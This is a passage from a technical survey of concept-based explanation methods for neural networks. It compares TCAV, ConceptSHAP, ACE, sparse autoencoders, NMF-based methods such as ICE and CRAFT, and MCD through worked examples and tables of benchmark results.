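TCAV misses both concepts of the two-feature XOR model from the previous section, whereas ConceptSHAP credits them equally. With the features called a and b, the smooth version of the model is

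f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab

The derivative for a is 1 − 2b and the derivative for b is 1 − 2a. Two of the four possible inputs belong to the class with output 1:

| Input (a, b) | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Each derivative is positive on one of the two inputs, so both TCAV scores are 0.5. Averaging the derivatives to include their size doesn't help, because they average to zero. Their absolute values average to 1, which shows the dependence but not whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

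TCAV scores also depend on how the model behaves between real inputs. The function sin²(π(a + b)/2) matches XOR on all four possible inputs, but its derivatives are zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both TCAV scores would be 0 instead of 0.5.

ConceptSHAP needs only the completeness of the four subsets. It is 0 for the empty set, 0 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 1 for both together. Whichever concept comes first adds 0, and the one that comes second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

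s_a = s_b = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

Both methods give 0.5, but a TCAV score of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, while a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5 is half of the dictionary's perfect completeness. With m features instead of two, each concept's ConceptSHAP score would be 1/m.

### Duplicates can change the ranking

A ConceptSHAP score depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. For example, suppose concepts 1 and 2 are duplicates, such as two vectors for the same tyre, and concept 3 is a police logo. The subsets have the following completeness:

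- Concept 1 alone, concept 2 alone, or both together: 0.5
- Concept 3 alone: 0.3
- Concept 3 with either or both of the duplicates: 0.9

The three concepts can arrive in six orders. The table shows how much completeness each one adds.

| Order of arrival | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
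| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.267** | **0.267** | **0.367** |

The logo ranks first. Now remove concept 2, which leaves the completeness of the dictionary at 0.9. If concept 1 arrives first, it adds 0.5 and concept 3 adds 0.4. If concept 3 arrives first, it adds 0.3 and concept 1 adds 0.6. The scores become

s₁ = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55

s₃ = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35

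The tyre now ranks first. The model and the information in the dictionary are the same, but the ranking has reversed because the tyre's credit is no longer split with a copy.

Automatic methods often return near-duplicates, so this can easily happen. ACE can list several kinds of ocean surface, and when Yeh and colleagues ran it on artificial shapes, it returned the same shape more than once. They removed near-copies from their own animal dictionary, but two vectors with an inner product of 0.94, just below their threshold, would both have stayed and split the credit. The threshold can therefore affect which concept ranks highest.

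Removing similar vectors also misses some kinds of duplicate. The vectors for "tyre" and "asphalt" may point in different directions, yet carry much the same information about the class if the two concepts nearly always appear together. ConceptSHAP would divide the credit between them too.

If the analyst can identify duplicates, adding up their scores largely solves the problem. In the example, the two tyre concepts have a combined score of 0.533, close to the 0.55 that one has alone. A simpler score that measures only the loss from removing one concept would do worse than ConceptSHAP, because removing either tyre concept causes no loss and both would score 0. TCAV gives each copy full credit, so removing one doesn't change the ranking of the others.

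### Recoverable accuracy and causal effects

ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps g recover the correct answers, which can differ from the concept's effect inside the model. Suppose a model has two features, a and b, which are always equal in the data, and its output is a. Since g can recover a from b, the completeness is 1 for a alone, for b alone and for both together. Each concept gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5, although changing b would never change the model's output.

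TCAV gives the right answer here if the vectors are correct. The derivative is 1 for a and 0 for b, so their TCAV scores are 1 and 0. But if a and b always appear together, an analyst would struggle to find examples that give them separate vectors.

A similar difference appears in a real model that classifies film reviews. Concept 2, the milder complaints, has a higher ConceptSHAP score than concept 1, the direct attacks on a film (0.306 against 0.280). But adding phrases from concept 1 to the reviews lowered the average prediction much more than adding phrases from concept 2. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with weakly negative reviews that concept 1 can't explain. If so, its higher score reflects the number of reviews it helps to classify, not how strongly its phrases affect the prediction.

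Toker and colleagues compared ConceptSHAP rankings with causal effects that they could measure. In their benchmark, a language model writes a text, such as a job application, from a list of concept values. It then writes the text again after the researchers change one value, with the writer's persona and the template held fixed. The causal effect of changing concept C from c to c′ is the resulting average change in the prediction of the model they are explaining:

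E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here "do" means the researchers set the value themselves instead of selecting texts that already have it. They recorded how often each explanation method ranked a pair of concepts in the same order as their causal effects. A random ranking would be right half the time on average.

The strongest method overall was a form of matching. It looks for existing texts similar to the original but with the other value of the concept, then compares the model's predictions for them. The table shows averages over the three models on which Toker and colleagues ran both methods.

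| Dataset | ConceptSHAP | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Disease detection | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| CV screening | 0.46 | 0.85 |

(The paper prints an average of 0.448 for ConceptSHAP on CV screening, but its figures for the three models average 0.464.)

ConceptSHAP was below 0.5 on all three datasets. Each dataset has only seven or eight concepts, so this could be chance, but there is no sign that the rankings followed the causal effects. This may be partly because Toker and colleagues used hand-built vectors, which might have represented the concepts poorly. The causal effects also include indirect ones. In the CV data, changing an applicant's gender can change their education and work experience, and the measured effect of gender includes the results of those changes, while ConceptSHAP would credit education and experience separately.

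### Scores based on interventions

Some recent methods keep the Shapley formula but replace completeness with changes in the model's own output. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) masks concepts in the input signal and runs the original model on each combination. (Its name is unrelated to Kumar and Ahuja's abbreviation for ConceptSHAP.) *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) applies the idea to language-model prompts. It scores a set of concepts by how similar the model's response to those concepts is to a target, which can be the original response, a reference text or an aspect such as sentiment.

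Neither method needs a g to reconstruct activations or a correct label to compare with the output. In the example where b always equals a, masking b would leave the output unchanged, so b would correctly get a score of 0. However, a masked signal or an incomplete prompt may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Duplicates would still share credit because of the Shapley formula itself.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) intervene on concepts inside networks that pass every prediction through a layer of labelled concepts. In one task, an aircraft follows another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. The researchers take two situations that differ in one respect, such as climbing or diving, and replace the concept representations in one with those from the other, step by step. They run the rest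 of the network after each step and average the changes in its output over all replacement orders, which gives Shapley values for the switch between situations.

An earlier network of this type recognised the two pairs of concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy, but the two concepts present in a situation accounted for only 50% of the effect on the output, the same as if all four had equal effects. In the network that Rountree and colleagues trained to align concepts with their effects, the share was 94.5%.

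They used a simpler test on a network that classifies bird photographs from 112 attributes. They set each attribute to zero, meaning "absent", in turn and measured the change in the output. The network predicted the attributes with 97.7% accuracy, but 58.4% of the total change came from attributes that were already labelled absent. Setting these to zero could change the output only if the network had given them nonzero values. Its predictions must therefore have depended partly on these leftover values, which a list of the bird's visible attributes would not reveal.

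This approach is harder to apply to a dictionary extracted from an ordinary network, because the network's output doesn't depend on the concept scores alone. An analyst could change the scores in the reconstructed model h(g(v(x))), but some of the measured effects might come from g.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a complete causal account of n components requires interventions on every subset, or 2ⁿ runs of the model, because the components' effects need not add up. Testing one concept at a time isn't enough. Removing either of the duplicate tyre concepts leaves completeness at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.3.

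## What happened when the dictionaries were tested side by side

Nobody seems to have tested all three kinds of dictionary on the same model in one experiment. Yeh and colleagues compared their method, ConceptSHAP, with ACE, and later researchers compared dictionaries built from labelled concepts with newer automatic ones. The table shows how the three methods differ.

| | Hand-built | ACE | Completeness-trained |
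|---|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | People's ideas | Clusters of image segments | Vectors trained on the model's task |
| Labels needed | Examples of every concept | Class labels | Class labels |
| Scope | Any class | One class | All classes together |
| Data types | Images, text, tables | Images | Images, text |
| What is optimised | Separating examples from counterexamples | Similarity within clusters | Accuracy from concept scores, plus a regulariser |
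| How entries get names | Chosen in advance | People inspect the segments | People inspect the nearest patches or phrases |
| Main failure | Omits what nobody thought of | Repeats concepts | Can mix concepts that occur together |

### Finding five shapes among fifteen

To compare the methods, Yeh and colleagues needed a model whose correct concepts they knew in advance. They drew images containing up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross, in random colours and positions. Each shape had an independent 50% chance of appearing. The model had to predict 15 yes-or-no targets that depended on only five of the shapes. One target was whether shape 3 was present. Five others involved XOR, for example "shape 4 or shape 5 but not both". A good dictionary for this model should contain only the five relevant shapes.

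"On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks" extracted five concepts with each of five methods: its own, two versions of ACE, k-means and principal component analysis. One version of ACE used superpixels, as in the original, and the other used the same image patches as the paper's own method.

Twenty people each saw the concepts from two randomly chosen methods, so eight people judged each method. For every concept, they looked at the ten closest image parts and picked the shape most common among them. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes each person found. Someone picking shapes at random would find about 1.5.

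| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| Completeness-trained | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The alignment score needs no human judges. For each of the five relevant shapes, it takes the concept vector that best separates images with the shape from images without it, then averages the accuracies. Each shape is in half of the images, so a useless vector would score about 0.5. The researchers didn't compute this score for ACE with superpixels because the score works on patches and would have unfairly penalized that version.

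The middle column helps explain ACE's low score. People mostly agreed about which shape each of ACE's concepts showed, so the concepts were easy to recognise, but some repeated a shape or showed one that the targets didn't depend on. An experiment that only measured whether the concepts made sense to people would have found little difference between ACE and the winning method.

Yeh and colleagues describe three kinds of failure among the competing methods. Two of ACE's five concepts were the same shape. One principal component mixed two shapes, which both appeared in all ten of its closest image parts. One k-means concept showed a shape irrelevant to the targets.

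"On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks", which introduced ConceptSHAP, plots completeness against the number of concepts for the shapes and the animal photographs. Its dictionary had the highest completeness of all the methods on both datasets.

### What the shapes test can support

The completeness curves are weak evidence for the new method, because it is the only one that trains its vectors to maximise completeness. They mainly confirm that the training works. The recovery of the five shapes is more convincing, because the shapes are not part of the training objective and a dictionary whose vectors mixed several shapes could have been equally complete.

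However, the results from the eight judges are less independent than they look, because all eight saw the same pictures. Each judge found exactly three relevant shapes with the patch version of ACE and five with the completeness-trained dictionary. The experiment essentially compares one dictionary per method, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the clustering or the training. They did vary the settings of their own method, which made little difference.

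The judges were graduate students who knew some machine learning. Their background probably matters little for recognising a cross, but it would matter more for naming concepts in photographs.

A bigger concern is that the test may have been unfair to ACE, which is designed to explain one class at a time but here had to supply a single dictionary for 15 targets. Yeh and colleagues ran it with 15 clusters and report that they chose concepts by TCAV score, but not how they combined the scores for different targets. For the animal photographs, they used 150 clusters for 50 classes, or three per class, whereas ACE normally starts with 25 per class.

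The XOR targets also put ACE at a disadvantage, since TCAV scores can miss concepts that act through XOR. But they can't fully explain ACE's result, because every relevant shape also affects a target with a simpler rule. One target is positive if shape 2, 3 or 4 is present, and another if shape 1, 4 or 5 is present, so TCAV scores for those two targets could in principle have identified all five shapes.

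The k-means result suggests another explanation. The patch version of ACE also uses k-means, but it makes more clusters and then selects among them by TCAV score. Plain k-means with five clusters did better (3.75 against 3.0), although it doesn't use the model's output. ACE's extra clusters may have included duplicates, and since the TCAV score doesn't penalise duplicates, ACE may then have selected them.

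Plain k-means also did surprisingly well. Five different shapes picked at random would include only 1.7 relevant ones on average. The model's activations presumably represented the five useful shapes more strongly than the other ten, which made them easier to find. In a model trained on photographs, the useful concepts may not stand out so clearly.

No independent group seems to have repeated this test, or compared how well ACE and the completeness-trained dictionary recover known concepts in another model. Kumar and Ahuja observe that each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness, so the published scores are not comparable. Their benchmark measures faithfulness, not whether people recognise the concepts. *CEBaB* runs ConceptSHAP on a hand-built dictionary, so it doesn't compare ACE with the completeness-trained dictionary.

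### Labelled dictionaries as a yardstick

The shapes test had no hand-built dictionary. In the ACE paper, Ghorbani and colleagues compared ACE's concepts with hand-labelled ones, but only in the odd-one-out test. Better evidence for comparing hand-built and automatic dictionaries comes from language models. There, the automatic method is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

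In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a labelled dictionary to judge automatic ones. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

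Their labelled dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

u(John) = average of a over sentences where John is repeated − average of a over all sentences

The overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute, approximates the activations for any sentence. To make the model treat Paul as the repeated name, the researchers subtract u(John) and add u(Paul).

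The comparison covered the labelled dictionary and two sets of sparse autoencoders, one trained on sentences from the task and the other on general web text. The first test replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from each dictionary and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. The labelled dictionary preserved the preference well. The task-trained autoencoders did significantly worse, and those trained on web text did worse still.

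In the second test, the researchers changed an attribute by editing dictionary entries. They checked whether the model's answer matched the one it gave when they inserted activations from a sentence that had the new attribute. With the labelled dictionary, swapping one vector for another gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. The task-trained autoencoders could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but only by changing more entries. The web-text autoencoders often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, and the changes sometimes replaced almost the whole activation.

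This second test didn't penalise an autoencoder for dividing the task into unfamiliar concepts, because for each sentence, an algorithm chose which entries to change without using any human interpretation of them. The researchers also trained autoencoders on the task while keeping the dictionary vectors fixed at their random starting values. These gave about as much control as the autoencoders trained on web text, which suggests that the vectors learned from web text offered little advantage for this task.

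The autoencoders found many entries that people could interpret, and these fitted what earlier research had found about the model. But they could miss a concept that mattered. At one point in the model, the name that appears once and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the vectors for the first were slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, autoencoders consistently found entries for the names that appear once and few for the repeated names. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names. Like principal component analysis, autoencoders favour large signals even if these matter no more to the output.

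The opposite problem also occurred. An attribute with only two values could be spread over many entries, most of which had no clear interpretation.

These results show what a labelled dictionary can achieve when people already know the right concepts. Makelov and colleagues took their three attributes from earlier work that had traced in detail how GPT-2 Small does this task. They found that the choice of attributes was crucial, but nobody has a list of the right attributes for most of what a model does. They also didn't tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

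*SAGE* (2024), a follow-up, repeated the task with autoencoder dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 entries. The larger one rebuilt the activations better, but both fell short of the labelled dictionary, which scored above 0.95 for preserving the model's behaviour and succeeded in over 90% of edits. For some attributes, even changing 16 autoencoder entries had no significant effect on the model's predictions.

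### Five hundred concepts in a larger model

A test on one sentence pattern in a small model is narrow. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled and automatic dictionaries on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma-2 language models. It used 144 short texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept. Another language model wrote the texts for less than a cent per concept.

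The tests measured whether each vector could detect its concept in new texts, and whether adding it to the model's activations (steering) made the model write about the concept. The detection score is the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated how well the output expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. These ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

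| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder entry with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The labelled dictionaries were clearly better at detection, but how well they steered depended on how the researchers computed the vectors. The linear classifier, the usual way to build a vector for TCAV, steered worse than the autoencoder. The difference of averages used the same examples as the classifier, detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as well. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' finding that the vector that best separates examples need not best represent the concept.

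Much of the autoencoder's poor detection was a problem with names. Its entries got their names from an automatic process, in which a language model describes what activates each one. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled texts to choose the best entry for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a suitable entry under a different name. (Simply counting words scored 0.914, so the texts made detection rather easy.)

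The 500 concepts also came from the autoencoders' own lists of entry names. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an automatic dictionary lacks a concept that a person would want, and the labelled methods never had to come up with the concepts themselves.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better names would also improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched autoencoder entries to tags by checking which entries were active in posts with each tag, dropped entries that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the websites, these entries steered the model about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting was still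 better.

This result partly restores the case for the autoencoder, but the comparison favors it. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best-matching entries, whereas AxBench tested a sample of concepts that included poor ones. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and the new topics seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Still, the entries seem to have been better than one would expect from their automatic names. Removing the filter that selected entries by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so entries that matched a topic in people's posts usually also influenced what the model wrote about it.

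Their method also falls between the two kinds of dictionary, because an algorithm found the vectors without labels and people's tags then determined which ones to use and what to call them. An analyst who already has labelled examples of a concept can compute its vector directly, so the main reason to use an autoencoder is to find concepts that nobody has listed. *Position* (2025) likewise recommends autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, for example when generating hypotheses, but accepts that they do poorly at detecting and steering known ones.

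### Dictionaries that don't depend on the model

All of these dictionaries consist of vectors in one model's activation space, so they can't be used directly on another model. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid this by defining concepts in the input itself. Their method, DictXAI, writes an image or signal x as a weighted sum of a few dictionary elements plus a remainder:

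x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K + d₀

Each d is a pattern with the same format as the input, such as a short edge at a particular place and angle. Most of the weights α are zero. The remainder d₀ contains whatever the dictionary doesn't describe. Because the sum equals x exactly, the model's prediction doesn't change, and a standard attribution method can divide that prediction among the elements and the remainder. If the dictionary lacks an important pattern, the remainder can get a high score, which the analyst can take as a sign that something is missing. None of the three methods in the first table provides such a sign for an individual prediction.

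Schnake and colleagues compared a curated dictionary with a learned one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The curated dictionary had about 10,000 striped patterns, defined by a formula with settings for position, size and angle. The learned one had 800 patterns that an algorithm had fitted to the training images. On the same 1,000 test images, the learned dictionary described the digits with a mean squared error of 0.017, about half the curated dictionary's 0.032, using less than a tenth as many patterns.

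The curated patterns are easier to interpret, because each has a known position, size and angle. For example, an analyst can plot the scores by angle to see which strokes the model relies on. The learned patterns look like pieces of pen strokes and have no such description. They can include patterns that nobody thought to define, but they need plenty of training data. The researchers compared only how well the dictionaries describe the images, not whether people understood one kind of explanation better than the other.

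The researchers used both kinds of dictionary in applications. For a learned dictionary, they added a watermark to every "6" in the MNIST training set, so that a model could recognise sixes by the watermark alone. They then removed from the training images the dictionary elements that overlapped most with the watermark, and trained a new model. For all three kinds of watermark they tried, the new model's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean images, when tested on images where the watermark appeared equally often on every digit. The researchers supplied the watermark's location, so this is evidence that the dictionary can separate a known watermark from the digit, but not that it would discover an unknown one.

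A curated dictionary worked well for heart recordings. The model classified the main spike of each heartbeat as narrow or wide, with 95% accuracy. Schnake and colleagues used 300,000 waveforms of known width, based on earlier work on heart signals. The scores indicated that the model detected wide spikes and predicted "narrow" when it detected none. If so, noise that hid the wide spikes should make it predict "narrow" more often, and it did when the researchers added moderate noise. Without this finding, a doctor might have taken "narrow" as a sign of a healthy heart when the model had failed to read the signal.

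The curated dictionary succeeded here because specialists already describe heartbeats by the width of their waves. The approach would probably have more trouble with basketball jerseys, because each element is a fixed pattern of pixels and the dictionary would need a separate element for every position, size and colour of jersey. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the number of elements can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and that the method doesn't yet work on raw text.

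A dictionary learned in activation space can also cover several models to some extent. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three image models. It accounted for 54% of the variation in the models' activations, and adding a separate dictionary for each model raised this only to 60%. Most of what the dictionaries captured was therefore common to the three models, but they left 40% of the variation unaccounted for.

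## Later dictionaries: factorisation, subspaces and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and ACE's clustering step both belong to a family of methods that rebuild a model's activations as weighted sums of concept vectors. Most later methods in this family were designed to fix a particular fault in an earlier one.

### One equation for several methods

Fel and colleagues write the methods in a common form. Suppose an analyst runs n image patches through the first part of the network, and the chosen layer produces p numbers for each patch. The activations form a matrix A with n rows and p columns. The aim is to find two smaller matrices such that

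A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concept vectors, so V is the dictionary. Each row of U holds k weights, which give the amount of each concept in one patch. Every method tries to make the squared difference between A and UVᵀ small, and the methods differ in the constraint they put on U or V:

- K-means, which ACE uses, allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so each patch has exactly one concept.
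- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the vectors in V to be perpendicular and of length 1.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V.
- A sparse autoencoder allows only a few non-zero weights in each row of U, and a small neural network computes them from the activations.

To see what the constraints do, suppose a layer produces three numbers. A tyre adds (2, 0, 1) to them and a police logo adds (0, 2, 1). A patch with a whole tyre and half a logo then has the activations

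1 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 2, 1) = (2, 1, 1.5)

If the two k-means cluster centres are the tyre and logo vectors, this patch is 1.12 from the tyre and 2.29 from the logo, so k-means assigns it to the tyre cluster. Its weights are then (1, 0), and the rebuilt activations, (2, 0, 1), leave out the logo. NMF can use the weights (1, 0.5), which rebuild the activations exactly.

PCA can rebuild them exactly too, but with different concepts. Its directions must be perpendicular, and the tyre and logo vectors have a dot product of 1, so they can't both be in the dictionary. If the amounts of tyre and logo vary independently and equally, PCA returns the directions of the two vectors' sum and difference, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). These same mixtures made some equally complete dictionaries hard to read.

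The difference vector contains a negative number, so NMF can't return it. NMF can't return the sum either if some patches show only a tyre and others show only a logo, because no other pair of non-negative vectors rebuilds both kinds of patch. But if every patch showed both, various mixtures would fit equally well. NMF therefore reduces the problem of tied dictionaries but doesn't remove it.

The dictionary that Yeh and colleagues train for completeness fits this scheme badly, because its training rewards correct predictions even when the rebuilt activations are far from the originals.

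### What each constraint costs

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, NMF and PCA on ten ImageNet classes, using the last layer before the class scores. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative error | Instability | Weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 95% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 44% |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0% |

The relative error is the size of the difference between A and UVᵀ divided by the size of A. Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the method runs on different subsets of the photographs. Lower is better for both. The three methods ranked in the same order on both measures for two other networks.

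PCA was bound to have the lowest error, since that is what it minimises. But its instability is a serious drawback. When the activations vary about equally in two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the principal components a long way, and an analyst would then have to rename them. PCA can also miss a concept that hardly varies. If every photograph of a dog shows the dog's head, the head contributes little to the variation between photographs.

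NMF's error is 0.03 higher than PCA's, but its instability is less than half as large. Fel and colleagues consider it the best compromise, which seems fair on these numbers. But none of the three methods rebuilds the activations well. A relative error of 0.57 means about a third of the activations' squared size is missing (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and the table doesn't measure whether the network's output depends on that third.

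### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE, the first method to replace ACE's clusters with non-negative factors, in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They tried several factorisations and found that non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) did best on both fidelity to the model and interpretability to people. ICE factorises the activations at each position of an internal layer, so it doesn't need to cut out segments, surround them with grey or enlarge them.

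It also lets the analyst go back from concepts to activations. UVᵀ has the same format as A, so the analyst can feed it directly into the second part of the network, h, and check whether the predictions stay the same. ACE as published has no such step, and Yeh and colleagues had to train an extra network for it.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) return to pieces of images but avoid ACE's grey borders by cutting square crops and enlarging them, arguing that modern training methods already show networks many cropped images. They also select photographs by the model's prediction instead of the correct label. If the model mistakes some ambulances for police vans, those ambulances help to build the police-van dictionary, which is useful for finding errors.

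When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts. This addresses a weakness of using a single layer, where the network may already have merged several properties.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. CRAFT multiplies each concept's weights by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score. A concept's index is the share of the variance in the class score that would remain, on average, if the multipliers of all the other concepts were fixed. For example, if the class score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two multipliers, the first concept contributes nine times as much variance as the second, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Both would get a TCAV score of 1. But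 the index has no sign, so 3m₁ − m₂ would give the same values.

In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. A saliency map of the same photograph didn't explain the mistake.

To test whether such explanations help people, Fel and colleagues showed participants photographs with a model's predictions and explanations, then asked them to predict the model's answers for new photographs. A score of 1 means participants did no better than people who had trained without explanations.

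| Task | CRAFT | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (a biased model) | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Fossil leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Two kinds of fox | 0.87 | 0.78 |

CRAFT beat ACE each time. Some of its lead came from heatmaps that show where each concept appears, but without them it still scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88. On the foxes, people did worse with either method than with no explanation, and none of the saliency methods in the same experiment helped either.

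### Concepts that need more than one direction

ICE and CRAFT still store each concept as a single vector. If the network represents tyres with several related directions, for instance because tyres differ in angle and lighting, a one-vector dictionary has to split "tyre" into several entries or leave out some of those directions. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of a set of vectors.

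MCD finds the subspaces in two steps. It first approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few others and clusters the vectors that are useful for rebuilding each other. It then uses PCA to find the main directions within each cluster, which span the concept. Whatever is perpendicular to all the concepts forms a residual.

This makes it possible to divide a class score exactly. Let φ be an image's activations at the last internal layer. Together, the m concepts and the residual split φ into parts that add up to it:

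φ = φ₁ + … + φₘ + φ_res

At this layer, the class score is φ·w + b, where w holds the class's weights and b is a constant. Multiplying each part by w gives

class score = φ₁·w + … + φₘ·w + φ_res·w + b

Each term except b is the contribution of one concept or of the residual. For a photograph of a police van, MCD found concepts that roughly correspond to windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most, and only the residual, which was mainly background, lowered the score.

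The sum depends on the network's own weights, so it needs no surrogate network or correct labels. But it would be just as exact for badly chosen concepts, because any set of non-overlapping subspaces, including random ones, splits φ into parts that add up to φ, and the contributions then add up too. Exactness does guarantee that a missing concept's influence is still counted somewhere in the sum. If no concept covers the police logo, the logo's influence goes either to the residual, where the analyst can see that something is unaccounted for, or to a concept whose subspace happens to overlap with it.

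MCD has its own completeness measure, the share of the squared length of w that lies outside the residual. For a version of ResNet-50 with improved training, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 one-dimensional components. However, each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, so MCD used roughly 210 directions per class, more than PCA did. MCD's explanation is shorter because each concept covers more directions, but a broad concept can be harder to name.

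The measure also varies a lot between networks. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached 0.89 on the original ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on the version with improved training, although both have the same architecture. An analyst who always used five concepts would explain much less of the second network and might not notice.

MCD's exact sum works only at a layer with nothing but linear operations after it, which in practice usually means the last one.

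### Better segments and masking inside the network

MCD's concepts were hard for people to understand. MCD works on the coarse grid of the network's last internal layer, so the regions it highlights are blocky and often don't follow the edges of objects. Grobrügge and colleagues combined MCD with segments in a method called HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD).

HU-MCD segments the photographs with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts and was trained on outlines drawn by people. ACE uses superpixels, which follow colour. HU-MCD also uses 400 photographs per class instead of ACE's 50, and sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph.

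It also gives the network the photograph and a mask that marks the segment, instead of placing the segment on grey. The first layer processes the whole photograph, which keeps a narrow strip of context around the segment. Each later layer discards values that depend only on the hidden area and pads the edge of the segment using neighbouring values. Without the strip, this padding could blur a tyre into a uniform patch, losing its shape. For segments larger than a quarter of the image, the method shrinks the mask slightly so that an object's outline doesn't show when the segment is supposed to be background.

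The test in which 41 people matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class also covered MCD and HU-MCD.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |

MCD did worse than ACE at matching, although people marked slightly more of its concepts as recognisable. Its concepts for a class were often so alike that people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. The last row counts only concepts that a participant described in their own words, and MCD's figure drops the most there.

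ACE did much worse here (43%) than in Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test (99%), probably because people had to tell apart concepts from the same class rather than just notice that five typical segments looked alike.

An experiment with CRAFT supports this explanation. Fel and colleagues also used an odd-one-out task, but they always took the odd crop from another concept of the same class. People with machine-learning expertise found it 70% of the time and others 61%, where guessing would give 20%. CRAFT's concepts are not ACE's, so this doesn't show how ACE would have done, but it suggests that spotting the odd one out is much harder within a class. (CRAFT's sub-concepts raised the figures to 75% and 67%, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.)

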